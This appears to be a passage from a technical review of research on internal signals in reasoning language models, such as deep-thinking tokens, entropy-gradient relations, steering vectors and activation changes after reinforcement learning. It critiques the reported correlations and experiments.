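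Counting "deep-thinking tokens", whose readings keep changing until late in the network, avoids averaging depth, but the count alone doesn't separate the two cases. Researchers could separate them by giving the base model and the RL-trained model the same text, grouping positions by the base model's output entropy, and comparing collapse depth within each group. They would also need to record how many tokens never settle, so that they don't mistake a change in output entropy for a change in depth.

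## Internal signals tested as predictors of correct reasoning

If a model reasons better when its predictions settle late, its correct answers should contain more late-settling tokens than its wrong ones. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation of this kind in reasoning models. Kim and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction on multiple-choice questions. Both studies examine only finished models, not earlier checkpoints, so they can't show whether RLVR produced the late settling.

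### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen and colleagues apply the logit lens to every layer and measure the JS divergence between each layer's reading and the output distribution. A token settles at the first layer l where

JS(output, layer l) ≤ 0.5

A token counts as a "deep-thinking token" if that layer is at or beyond 85% of the network's depth. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. A response's deep-thinking ratio is the fraction of its tokens that qualify.

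Chen and colleagues don't give a unit for the threshold, but it must be bits, because they also tried 0.75, which is above the maximum JS divergence in nats. When the output gives one token nearly all the probability, a layer's reading comes within 0.5 bits of the output once it gives that token about 29%. Such a token therefore counts as deep-thinking if none of the first 30 layers gave it that much.

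The definition doesn't quite capture predictions that keep changing until the late layers. A token that comes within the threshold at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 34 counts as settled at layer 10. Chen and colleagues add a running minimum to make the criterion stricter, but it doesn't change when a token first reaches the threshold.

Unlike collapse depth, the ratio doesn't automatically treat uncertain tokens as late. If the output is split evenly between "so" and "thus", the prediction counts as settled at a layer that gives each word 15%. In one GPT-OSS-120B answer, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late. The number 13, which was part of the answer, settled earlier once it had appeared in the text.

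### Correlations with accuracy

Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (also a mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond. They tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, plus Qwen3-30B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers. For each variant and benchmark, they sorted the responses into five equal groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for the other measures in the table. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the output distribution, so it is higher when the output is more concentrated.

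| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Negative correlations, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| Shorter length | 0.594 | 3 |
| Lower output entropy | 0.571 | 4 |
| Higher log-probability | 0.527 | 5 |
| Lower perplexity | 0.219 | 10 |

The ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in only two cases, both on AIME 2024. The correlation was −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. For Qwen3, more confident responses were also less accurate, with correlations of −0.680 for lower entropy and −0.857 for higher log-probability. Shorter responses were still more accurate, with a correlation of 0.869.

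The deep-thinking ratio predicts accuracy better than response length only when the average includes GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. That was the only variant whose longer responses were more accurate, on three of the four benchmarks. Without it, shorter length averages 0.75 and the deep-thinking ratio 0.68.

The ratio may also partly measure length. If repeated material tends to settle earlier, as the number 13 did, a long response that keeps returning to the same quantities will have a lower ratio. Chen and colleagues show two GPT-OSS-120B answers to one geometry problem. The wrong answer has a lower ratio than the correct one (13.9% versus 19.0%), but it contains more deep-thinking tokens (about 3,850 versus 710) because it is much longer (27,724 tokens versus 3,725). Comparing responses of similar length would show whether the ratio adds anything to length as a predictor of correctness.

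A correlation over five groups is also fragile. Log-probability and perplexity rank responses in the same order, so they should produce the same groups with the same accuracies. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation is 0.616 for higher log-probability and −0.677 for lower perplexity. If both calculations used the same responses, they can differ only in the spacing between the groups.

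The result also depends on how one measures distance between layers. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the ratio's correlation with accuracy is 0.869 with JS divergence, 0.633 with cosine distance and −0.698 with KL divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the KL result to numerical instability, but they kept the threshold at 0.5, which is much stricter for KL. If the output distribution puts all its probability on one token, a layer has to give that token at least 61% to come within 0.5 nats by KL, compared with 29% for 0.5 bits by JS. Tightening the JS threshold to 0.25 bits, which requires about 58%, also weakened the relationship in a test with GPT-OSS-20B.

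The relationship reverses when we compare reasoning effort levels instead of individual responses. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort lowered its deep-thinking ratio but made it more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model does less work per token at higher effort but writes more tokens, and they caution against comparing ratios across models or modes. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a measure of how much activations change as a response proceeds. In Qwen3-4B on GPQA-Diamond, this measure was largest with thinking mode off, although the model was substantially more accurate with thinking mode on.

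Models also differ in how late their tokens settle. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) reports that the share of tokens settling in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. A higher deep-thinking ratio after RLVR would therefore not be evidence of better reasoning.

### Groups of responses and single responses

Averaging over groups removes most of the variation between individual responses, so a high correlation can hide a weak predictor. Suppose five equal groups have accuracies of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. The groups lie on a straight line, so their correlation with accuracy is 1. For single responses, the correlation between group number and correctness is

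r = (standard deviation of the group accuracies) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the overall accuracy. Here this is 0.071/0.5, or 0.14, and the AUROC is 0.58. Someone who picked a response from the top group would still be wrong 40% of the time. Groups at 50.0%, 50.1%, 50.2%, 50.3% and 50.4% would also have a correlation of 1, although their differences would have no practical use.

Chen and colleagues don't report correlations for single responses. The token-confidence measure in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) correlated with accuracy at only 0.197 to 0.367 in five reasoning models, much lower than their grouped correlations. It is a different signal, but the result suggests that their correlations would also be lower without grouping. Collapse depth is a similarly weak predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

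As with collapse depth, some of the correlation could also come from mixing responses to different questions, if responses to easier questions have higher ratios.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a response is correct. Without reading a DeepSeek-R1 response, the researchers predicted its correctness from whether the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, usually using just one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873 over 192,315 responses, and 0.917 for a Llama model's responses on GPQA-Diamond. Studies that train a classifier, or "probe", on internal activations report AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95.

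Some probes may work early because the first reasoning step already shows whether the question is hard for the model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that read only the first step reached an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of its performance on the full response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early activations added little to predictions across questions once difficulty was taken into account. But they still helped distinguish a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question, which difficulty alone can't explain.

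### Choosing which responses get a vote

Choosing among responses to one problem is a better test of the deep-thinking ratio, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses per problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote among their final answers. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens, so they could stop generating the other half early. The table gives accuracy in percent.

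| Model | Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | Average single response | 80.0 | 81.6 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| | Vote of all 48 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| | Vote of the shortest half | 87.3 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| | Vote of the half with highest self-certainty | 87.3 | 91.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| | Vote of the half with highest ratio | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
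| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Average single response | 81.2 | 86.3 | 55.7 | 66.9 |
| | Vote of all 48 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 67.8 |
| | Vote of the shortest half | 90.0 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| | Vote of the half with highest self-certainty | 86.7 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| | Vote of the half with highest ratio | 90.0 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 69.7 |

Selecting by ratio never lowered accuracy compared with the full vote and used about half as many tokens. Chen and colleagues don't compare it with a vote of 24 random responses, which would also use half the tokens. Voting accounts for most of the improvement over a single response. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the full vote adds 12.7 points and selection adds another 2.0, which is less than one problem in 30. Another of their tables lists the full vote's score on that benchmark as 90.0%, so the score varies between tables by more than selection adds.

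It's also unclear what the ratio measures over the first 50 tokens. At a ratio of around 16%, they would include about eight deep-thinking tokens, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, as large as the difference between the two geometry answers. If the ratio measured how much thought had gone into the solution, calculating it over more of the solution should improve the result, but the first 50 tokens gave 94.7%, the first 2,000 gave 92.0%, and the whole response gave 94.0%.

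### Wrong answers that settle later

Kim and colleagues studied single-token answers to multiple-choice questions in five models, on 17 versions of 11 datasets. They used the tuned lens to find the model's probabilities for the answer letters at each layer. They defined prediction depth as the layer from which the final answer remains the most probable through to the output. Unlike the deep-thinking criterion, prediction depth counts a late change of answer.

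The probability of the chosen letter rose sharply at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though it ended lower for wrong answers. Wrong answers still tended to have slightly greater prediction depth. Kim and colleagues write that 97% of the correlations between wrongness and depth were positive and 80% were below 0.3, but in their table 81 of 85 (95%) were positive and 58 (68%) were below 0.3. The highest correlation was 0.484, for Mistral-7B-Instruct on science questions.

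These correlations are much smaller than Chen and colleagues' average of 0.687, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because these are calculated over single questions rather than groups. If half the answers are correct and accuracy falls in even steps across five groups, a single-question correlation of magnitude 0.25 corresponds to accuracies of about 68% in the earliest-settling fifth and 32% in the latest, while the correlation over the five groups would be −1. The studies do conflict on direction, since late settling goes with wrong answers in one and correct answers in the other.

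The difference in tasks could explain this. When a model answers with a single letter, it does all its work on the question in one pass through its layers. A hard question may leave two letters with similar probabilities, so that the top choice changes in a late layer and the answer is more often wrong. A reasoning model works through the problem in text, so its deep-thinking ratio is an average over thousands of tokens, most of which aren't the answer. A wrong response may also run long and repeat itself, which would lower its ratio.

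But the tasks may not be the whole explanation, because the studies also differ in their lenses, models and definitions of settling. Kim and colleagues tested no specialised reasoning models. In two of the models they did test, the gap in depth between wrong and correct answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model was more accurate, so higher accuracy didn't make late settling a sign of a correct answer. One could test the task explanation on GPQA, whose answers are also letters, by having the same model answer each question directly and after written reasoning, then comparing the depth at which the answer letter settles.

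### Entropy and gradients

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Inversion*, propose a signal that describes a model rather than a response. The signal is the rank correlation, across the tokens of a text, between output entropy and the size of the "logit gradient", which measures how sensitive the score for a token is to small changes in the model's weights. To calculate that size at each token, they take the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the gradient for each attention weight matrix, add these norms within each layer and average over layers.

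On mathematical reasoning text, the correlation was much more negative in the reasoning model than in the others. Yang and colleagues call this "entropy-gradient inversion" and describe it as a fingerprint of reasoning ability. They also tracked the correlation while training Qwen2.5-7B, and the last three rows of the table come from those runs.

| Model | Correlation of entropy and gradient size |
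|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | −0.171 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety-tuned | +0.148 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | −0.649 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | −0.494 |
| The same, then GRPO | −0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO alone | −0.318 |

The value of −0.649 can't come from reinforcement learning on the model itself, because DeepSeek trained it only to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the Qwen2.5-7B in the table isn't its base model. In Yang and colleagues' runs, supervised training accounts for 84% of the change from −0.171 to −0.556. GRPO alone moved the correlation in the same direction, but less than half as far. GRPO's smaller effect after supervised training might also have come from continued training of any kind, since the correlation in Llama-3.1-8B kept falling throughout 8,000 steps of supervised training.

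The choice of text may also matter. Yang and colleagues scored the models on OpenThoughts, a collection of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the base model, the distilled model had learned to imitate that style. They also used OpenThoughts for supervised training and don't mention setting part of it aside for scoring, so the correlation may partly reflect familiarity with the text. They report that the inversion also appears on general and safety-related text, which suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Scoring every model on its own answers and on another model's answers would help separate familiarity from other explanations.

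A negative correlation means that gradients tend to be larger at confident tokens. These are gradients of a logit, so they lack the factor (1 − π) that shrinks the training update at confident tokens. The negative correlation is therefore consistent with the finding that training updates are largest at uncertain tokens, and it doesn't show that confident tokens contribute more to learning.

Yang and colleagues' mathematical explanation has gaps. They argue that low entropy requires a high logit, which requires a long activation vector, which in turn means a large gradient. But entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so a prediction can be confident without a high logit. The derivation also uses the gradient of the output matrix, while the experiments measure attention gradients. If the derivation were correct, it would apply to every model, including the safety-tuned one with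 a positive correlation.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, found instead that longer activation vectors in the last quarter of the layers went with higher output entropy, with rank correlations from 0.52 to 0.67 in four models. They measured the vectors before the final normalisation, so the result isn't a direct test of the derivation, but it doesn't support the claim that confident tokens need longer vectors.

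Zhang, Ding and colleagues also used vector length to choose between responses, adding up the lengths over all tokens and the upper two-thirds of the layers. They report that the chosen responses were more accurate than average. Because the score is a sum, it favours long responses, which were usually less accurate in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Averaging the lengths per token would show whether vector length itself helps.

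To find out whether inversion improves reasoning, Yang and colleagues added it to the GRPO reward:

reward = accuracy reward − λ · (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between entropy and gradient size across the sentences of a response and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 67.0 with ordinary GRPO to 69.4, and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 70.7 to 72.9. Qwen3-4B scored 79.8 with both methods, and Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68.6 to 67.1.

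The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may not come from the penalty, because Yang and colleagues trained with the penalty at three times the learning rate they used for ordinary GRPO. At GRPO's learning rate, all four penalty strengths they tried scored between 66.2 and 66.6, below GRPO's 67.0. They don't report results for ordinary GRPO at the higher rate. They also don't compare ρ between correct and incorrect responses, so we don't know whether it can predict which answers are correct.

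## Comparing hidden activations directly, and the noise between training runs

Most of the evidence so far depends on turning activations into word probabilities, which adds the biases of KL and the logit lens. Researchers have also compared models' internals before and after reinforcement learning without that step. None of the four studies below separates confident positions from uncertain ones, so none directly tests whether RLVR moves activations more at one kind than the other. They do help explain how such a shift arises and how large it must be to stand out from the differences between repeated training runs.

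### Stronger connections between layers

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) measured how much each part of a model contributes to later parts. Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to a running vector, so the input to any block is the sum of the token's initial vector and all earlier blocks' outputs. A block's contribution to a later block is called an edge.

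The obvious way to score an edge is to delete it and see how much the model's loss changes, but this takes a separate run for each of more than 1,500 edges. Edge attribution patching estimates all the deletions from one forward and one backward pass:

score = −⟨∇L(H), O⟩

Here O is the earlier block's output, H is the input that O feeds into, and ∇L(H) is the gradient of the loss with respect to H. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the first part of its own answer. The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the contribution shrinks to zero, which is only roughly true when the contribution is large.

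Zhang, Hao and colleagues compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. The earlier model in each pair had already had supervised fine-tuning. Two of the later models were trained using GRPO and one using PPO, with a learned model grading each step of the solution. The fourth was trained using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers kept only problems that both models solved with answers of similar length, and cut the answers off at between 3% and 50% of the average length.

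In this study, "stronger" activation means higher activation intensity, which is the average absolute edge score. "More diverse" activation means that a histogram of the edge scores has higher entropy (unrelated to token entropy) and that the scores have lower kurtosis, so a few extreme edges dominate less. The table counts how often each change appeared across three mathematics benchmarks and up to four cut-offs.

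| Starting model | Further training | Higher intensity | Higher entropy of scores | Lower kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GRPO | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 3 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The exceptions for GRPO and PPO disappear at the longest cut-off, where intensity rose by 2% to 13% for DeepSeek-Math and by 13% to 20% for Mistral. Runs with the distilled Qwen pair ran out of memory at longer cut-offs. DPO lowered kurtosis every time but didn't consistently raise intensity. Zhang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to DPO training on stored answers, while GRPO and PPO keep sampling new ones. But they tested only one DPO pair, built on a different model, so DPO may not be the cause.

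The DPO pair also weakens the evidence linking intensity to reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH rose by 6.9 points, from 75.7% to 82.6%, without a clear rise in intensity. The two GRPO pairs improved by about as much, gaining 6.4 and 7.0 points.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at two sampling temperatures to test whether the internal changes cause the improvement. At 0.6, intensity rose more and accuracy on grade-school math problems reached 51.2%, while at 1.0 intensity rose less and accuracy stalled at around 36.5%. They consider this evidence of a causal effect, but temperature affects everything the model learns from. A run that learns less would probably show smaller internal changes whether or not intensity affects accuracy.

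The edge scores also depend on confidence, although the study doesn't split them by entropy. As in the GRPO update, the gradient is smaller at confident tokens, so a token with 50% probability counts about 70 times as much as one with 99.3%, other things being equal. Mistral's scores seem to show this effect. On MATH, its intensity before PPO was about 700 times lower at the 3% cut-off than at the 10% cut-off, probably because its solutions open with the same few predictable words.

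Intensity therefore mostly measures what happens at uncertain tokens. Each model was also scored on its own text, so intensity could rise simply because a model writes more uncertain tokens. Scoring both models on the same text, and reporting edge scores separately for confident and uncertain tokens, would remove this ambiguity.

### A nearly straight path through training

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the starting model write 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem, then ran many checkpoints from RLVR training over these same answers. For each token, they fitted a straight line to its log-probability over the training steps. The line's R² is the share of the variation in log-probability across checkpoints that the line accounts for.

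In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model trained further with GRPO, straight-line fits had a median R² of 0.83 for tokens and 0.85 for weights. Across 12 runs, which covered three RL algorithms and models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median for tokens ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. Activations followed a straight line even more closely, with an R² near 1 in every layer except the first.

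A line fitted to a random walk with no overall direction still has an average R² of about 0.44, because the walk tends to wander away from its starting point. The RLVR results are well above this, while a supervised run had a median of 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens. That run used a different model, different data and a learning rate a thousand times higher than most of the RL runs, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference.

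Wang and colleagues attribute the straight path to noise in the reward. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so patterns that recur across many answers add up and the rest cancels out. When they randomly flipped the sign of the loss at some tokens in supervised training, the median R² for weights rose from 0.43 to 0.58. This supports their explanation, but 0.58 is still well below 0.73, the lowest median among the RLVR runs.

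R² measures how straight a path is, regardless of its length. A token whose log-probability rises from −0.0100 to −0.0099 in equal steps has an R² of 1. A high R² for activations therefore doesn't show where RLVR changes them most.

Wang and colleagues come closer to this question when they group tokens by how much their log-probabilities varied. The log-probabilities of words such as "wait", "but" and "therefore" often changed a lot and linearly, while those of steps in a long division hardly changed. The two groups resemble the uncertain and confident tokens in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure entropy. Log-probabilities also tend to understate changes at confident positions. Sorting the activations in the same way would have avoided this problem.

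A layer's output can change because its own weights changed or because its input did. In the layer examined, most of the change came from the input, which carries the small adjustments of all the layers before it. Shifts can therefore build up with depth. This buildup could explain why activations moved most in the top layers of the audio model that He, Li and colleagues trained, even if training changed those layers' own weights no more than the other layers' weights.

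Because the path is nearly straight, one can extend it. Wang and colleagues took the logits of two checkpoints and continued the line between them:

logits(later) = logits(t₀) + α · (logits(t₁) − logits(t₀)), with α > 1

This raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark to 46.7%, from 44.8% with ordinary training. They also extrapolated the weights, alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps. The model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 steps for ordinary training.

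These interventions suggest that the overall direction of the change improves reasoning. They don't show which positions matter, since the extrapolation applies to all of them. Part of the benefit from extrapolating the logits could also come from sharper predictions, because if training has widened the gap between the two most likely tokens, extrapolation widens it further.

### The same vector at every position

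Some of RLVR's gain doesn't require changing the model's weights. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model and trained only a "steering vector" for each layer. The model adds the same vector to that layer's activations at every token. They trained the vectors with a reinforcement-learning method similar to GRPO, rewarding correct answers to math problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this means training about 100,000 numbers instead of 7 billion.

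The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Except in the greedy row, the models sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base model, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector, in a middle layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| One vector in every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
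| RL on all weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Vectors in every layer recovered 97% of the gain for Qwen and 96% for Llama, while a single vector recovered 87% for Qwen and 88% for Llama. But these percentages are measured from a base model that does badly because it samples at a high temperature. Greedy decoding alone recovers 36% of the gain for Qwen and 67% for Llama, so much of what the vectors recover, especially in Llama, could come from making the output less random.

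The last layer's vector is the easiest to interpret, because no later layer processes it. On its own, it recovered about half of Qwen's gain. Sinii and colleagues read the vector with the logit lens, without the normalisation. In Qwen, the top word was "To". In Llama, the top words were variants of "Step" and "final", though the match was much weaker. In both models, the vector raised probabilities mostly at the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt of the unmodified Qwen model raised its accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. "Alright" had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B-Base in the token-replacement experiments.

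This is a real example of the two-token arithmetic. The vector changes the activation by the same amount at every position, but the probabilities change mainly where "To" was already a plausible continuation. A comparison of outputs would therefore show a few large shifts and many tiny ones.

A vector added in an earlier layer has a less uniform effect across tokens, because later layers process it differently at each one. One layer later, the shifts at different tokens still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the mean shift. The similarity declined in later layers but stayed above 0.3. Sinii and colleagues averaged the similarity over all tokens, so we don't know whether the shifts at confident tokens grew or shrank compared with those at uncertain ones.

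Activation changes can also differ greatly and still have similar effects on accuracy. Vectors in most layers of Qwen brought similar gains, even though an early vector's effect was almost at right angles to a later layer's own vector by the time it reached that layer. At the final layer, the average effects of vectors from all earlier layers were similar to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, while the last layer's own vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. Comparing two models at one intermediate layer could therefore suggest that they had learned different things even when their outputs had changed in similar ways.

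The success of steering vectors shows that most of the gain, at least in these two models, doesn't depend on learning a separate adjustment for uncertain tokens. But ordinary RLVR, which trains all the weights, may reach a similar accuracy by some means other than adding a constant.

### How far apart repeated runs land

If two runs of the same training differ from each other as much as they differ from the base model, comparing just one of them with the base model may mostly measure chance. Zhang, Hao and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no repeated runs of the same training from the same starting model. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to write correct calls to software tools, using three methods and repeating each several times.

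They compared activations using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. In this case, the set had 32,768 features, of which 50 were active at a time. They gave each model 500 passages of general text and recorded which features in layer 14 were active together with which features in layer 22, at the last position of each passage. The 10,000 strongest pairs form the model's co-activation graph. The distance between two graphs is

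D = 1 − (pairs in both graphs) / (pairs in either graph)

For example, if two graphs share 9,700 of their 10,000 pairs, then D = 1 − 9,700/10,300, or about 0.058.

| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from base | Runs farther from base than any two runs from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
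| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly and reproducibly changed the graph on two different models, though the distance between two supervised runs was more than half their distance from the base model. The result for DPO was borderline. The GRPO runs were no farther from the base model than from each other, so Chen, Le and colleagues couldn't detect a change from GRPO.

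A small number of runs also gives weak statistical evidence, however large the effect. If training had no effect beyond the usual variation between runs, the base model would be like one more run. With four runs, the base model would then have up to a one-in-five chance of being the odd one out among the five models. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 runs. Chen, Le and colleagues later trained 20 supervised models, and all 20 were farther from the base than any two were from each other.

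They stress that failing to detect a change from GRPO does not show that there was none. One reason is that random differences between runs can hide a change the runs share. Suppose GRPO moves every run by the same amount c and adds a random displacement of size n in an unrelated direction. If D behaved like an ordinary distance, the distance from the base would be √(c² + n²) and the distance between two runs would be √2 · n. These are equal when c = n, so a shared change as large as the random part would look just like the GRPO row.

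That calculation assumes the base model's graph has no noise. Rebuilding a graph on a different type of GPU changed it by about as much as two runs differ, which suggests that tiny numerical differences can produce much of the variation. If every graph has such noise, including the base model's, we would expect equal distances even if GRPO had changed nothing, so the data fit both explanations.

A more practical limitation is that the graphs come from general text. GRPO must have changed something, because it raised accuracy on 100 held-out tool-calling problems by 36 percentage points (95% interval from 21 to 50). But when Chen, Le and colleagues used tool-calling text, the method couldn't detect even the change from supervised training, so it couldn't have ruled out a change from GRPO. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which could have widened the spread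 between them. The training was also short and the model small, whereas most of the other studies used long RLVR training on mathematics.

Chen, Le and colleagues also applied the method to the published *Tulu 3* models, which include two RLVR versions trained from the same DPO model. The graphs of the base and supervised models overlapped by 0.67, those of the supervised and DPO models by 0.80, and those of the DPO model and its two RLVR versions by 0.96 and 0.91. The graphs of the two RLVR versions overlapped with each other by 0.90. RLVR seems to have changed the graph much less than the earlier stages did, but two runs with different algorithms aren't enough to determine how much of the remaining change was noise.

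A reproducible change also may not be what makes a model better. Supervised training produced the clearest change to the graph, yet the interval for its 11-point gain in tool-calling accuracy includes zero. Disrupting features specific to the supervised model's graph affected its output more than disrupting random ones. But the results didn't show that supervised training had made those features more important, and Chen, Le and colleagues claim only a change in structure, not in mechanism.

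### Grouping activation shifts by token entropy

None of these four studies compares activation changes at confident and uncertain tokens. Chen, Le and colleagues read one position per passage, whatever the model's confidence there, and the other three report activation changes or edge scores without sorting positions by entropy. *Sparse but Critical* made the comparison for outputs, and Xing and colleagues made it for logit lens readings at image tokens. Doing the same for activations in generated text would be straightforward. One would give the base model and the RL-trained model the same answers, sort the positions by the base model's output entropy, and, at each layer, divide the length of the difference between the two models' activations by the length of the base model's activation.

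If RLVR acts much like a steering vector, these activation differences should be about as large at confident positions as at uncertain ones, even though KL rises with entropy. Larger differences at confident positions would extend Xing and colleagues' finding from images to text, without relying on the logit lens. If the differences are larger at uncertain positions, the output pattern reflects a real difference inside the network and isn't just an effect of the softmax. Repeating the measurement between two RL-trained models from separate runs would show how much of any difference is noise.
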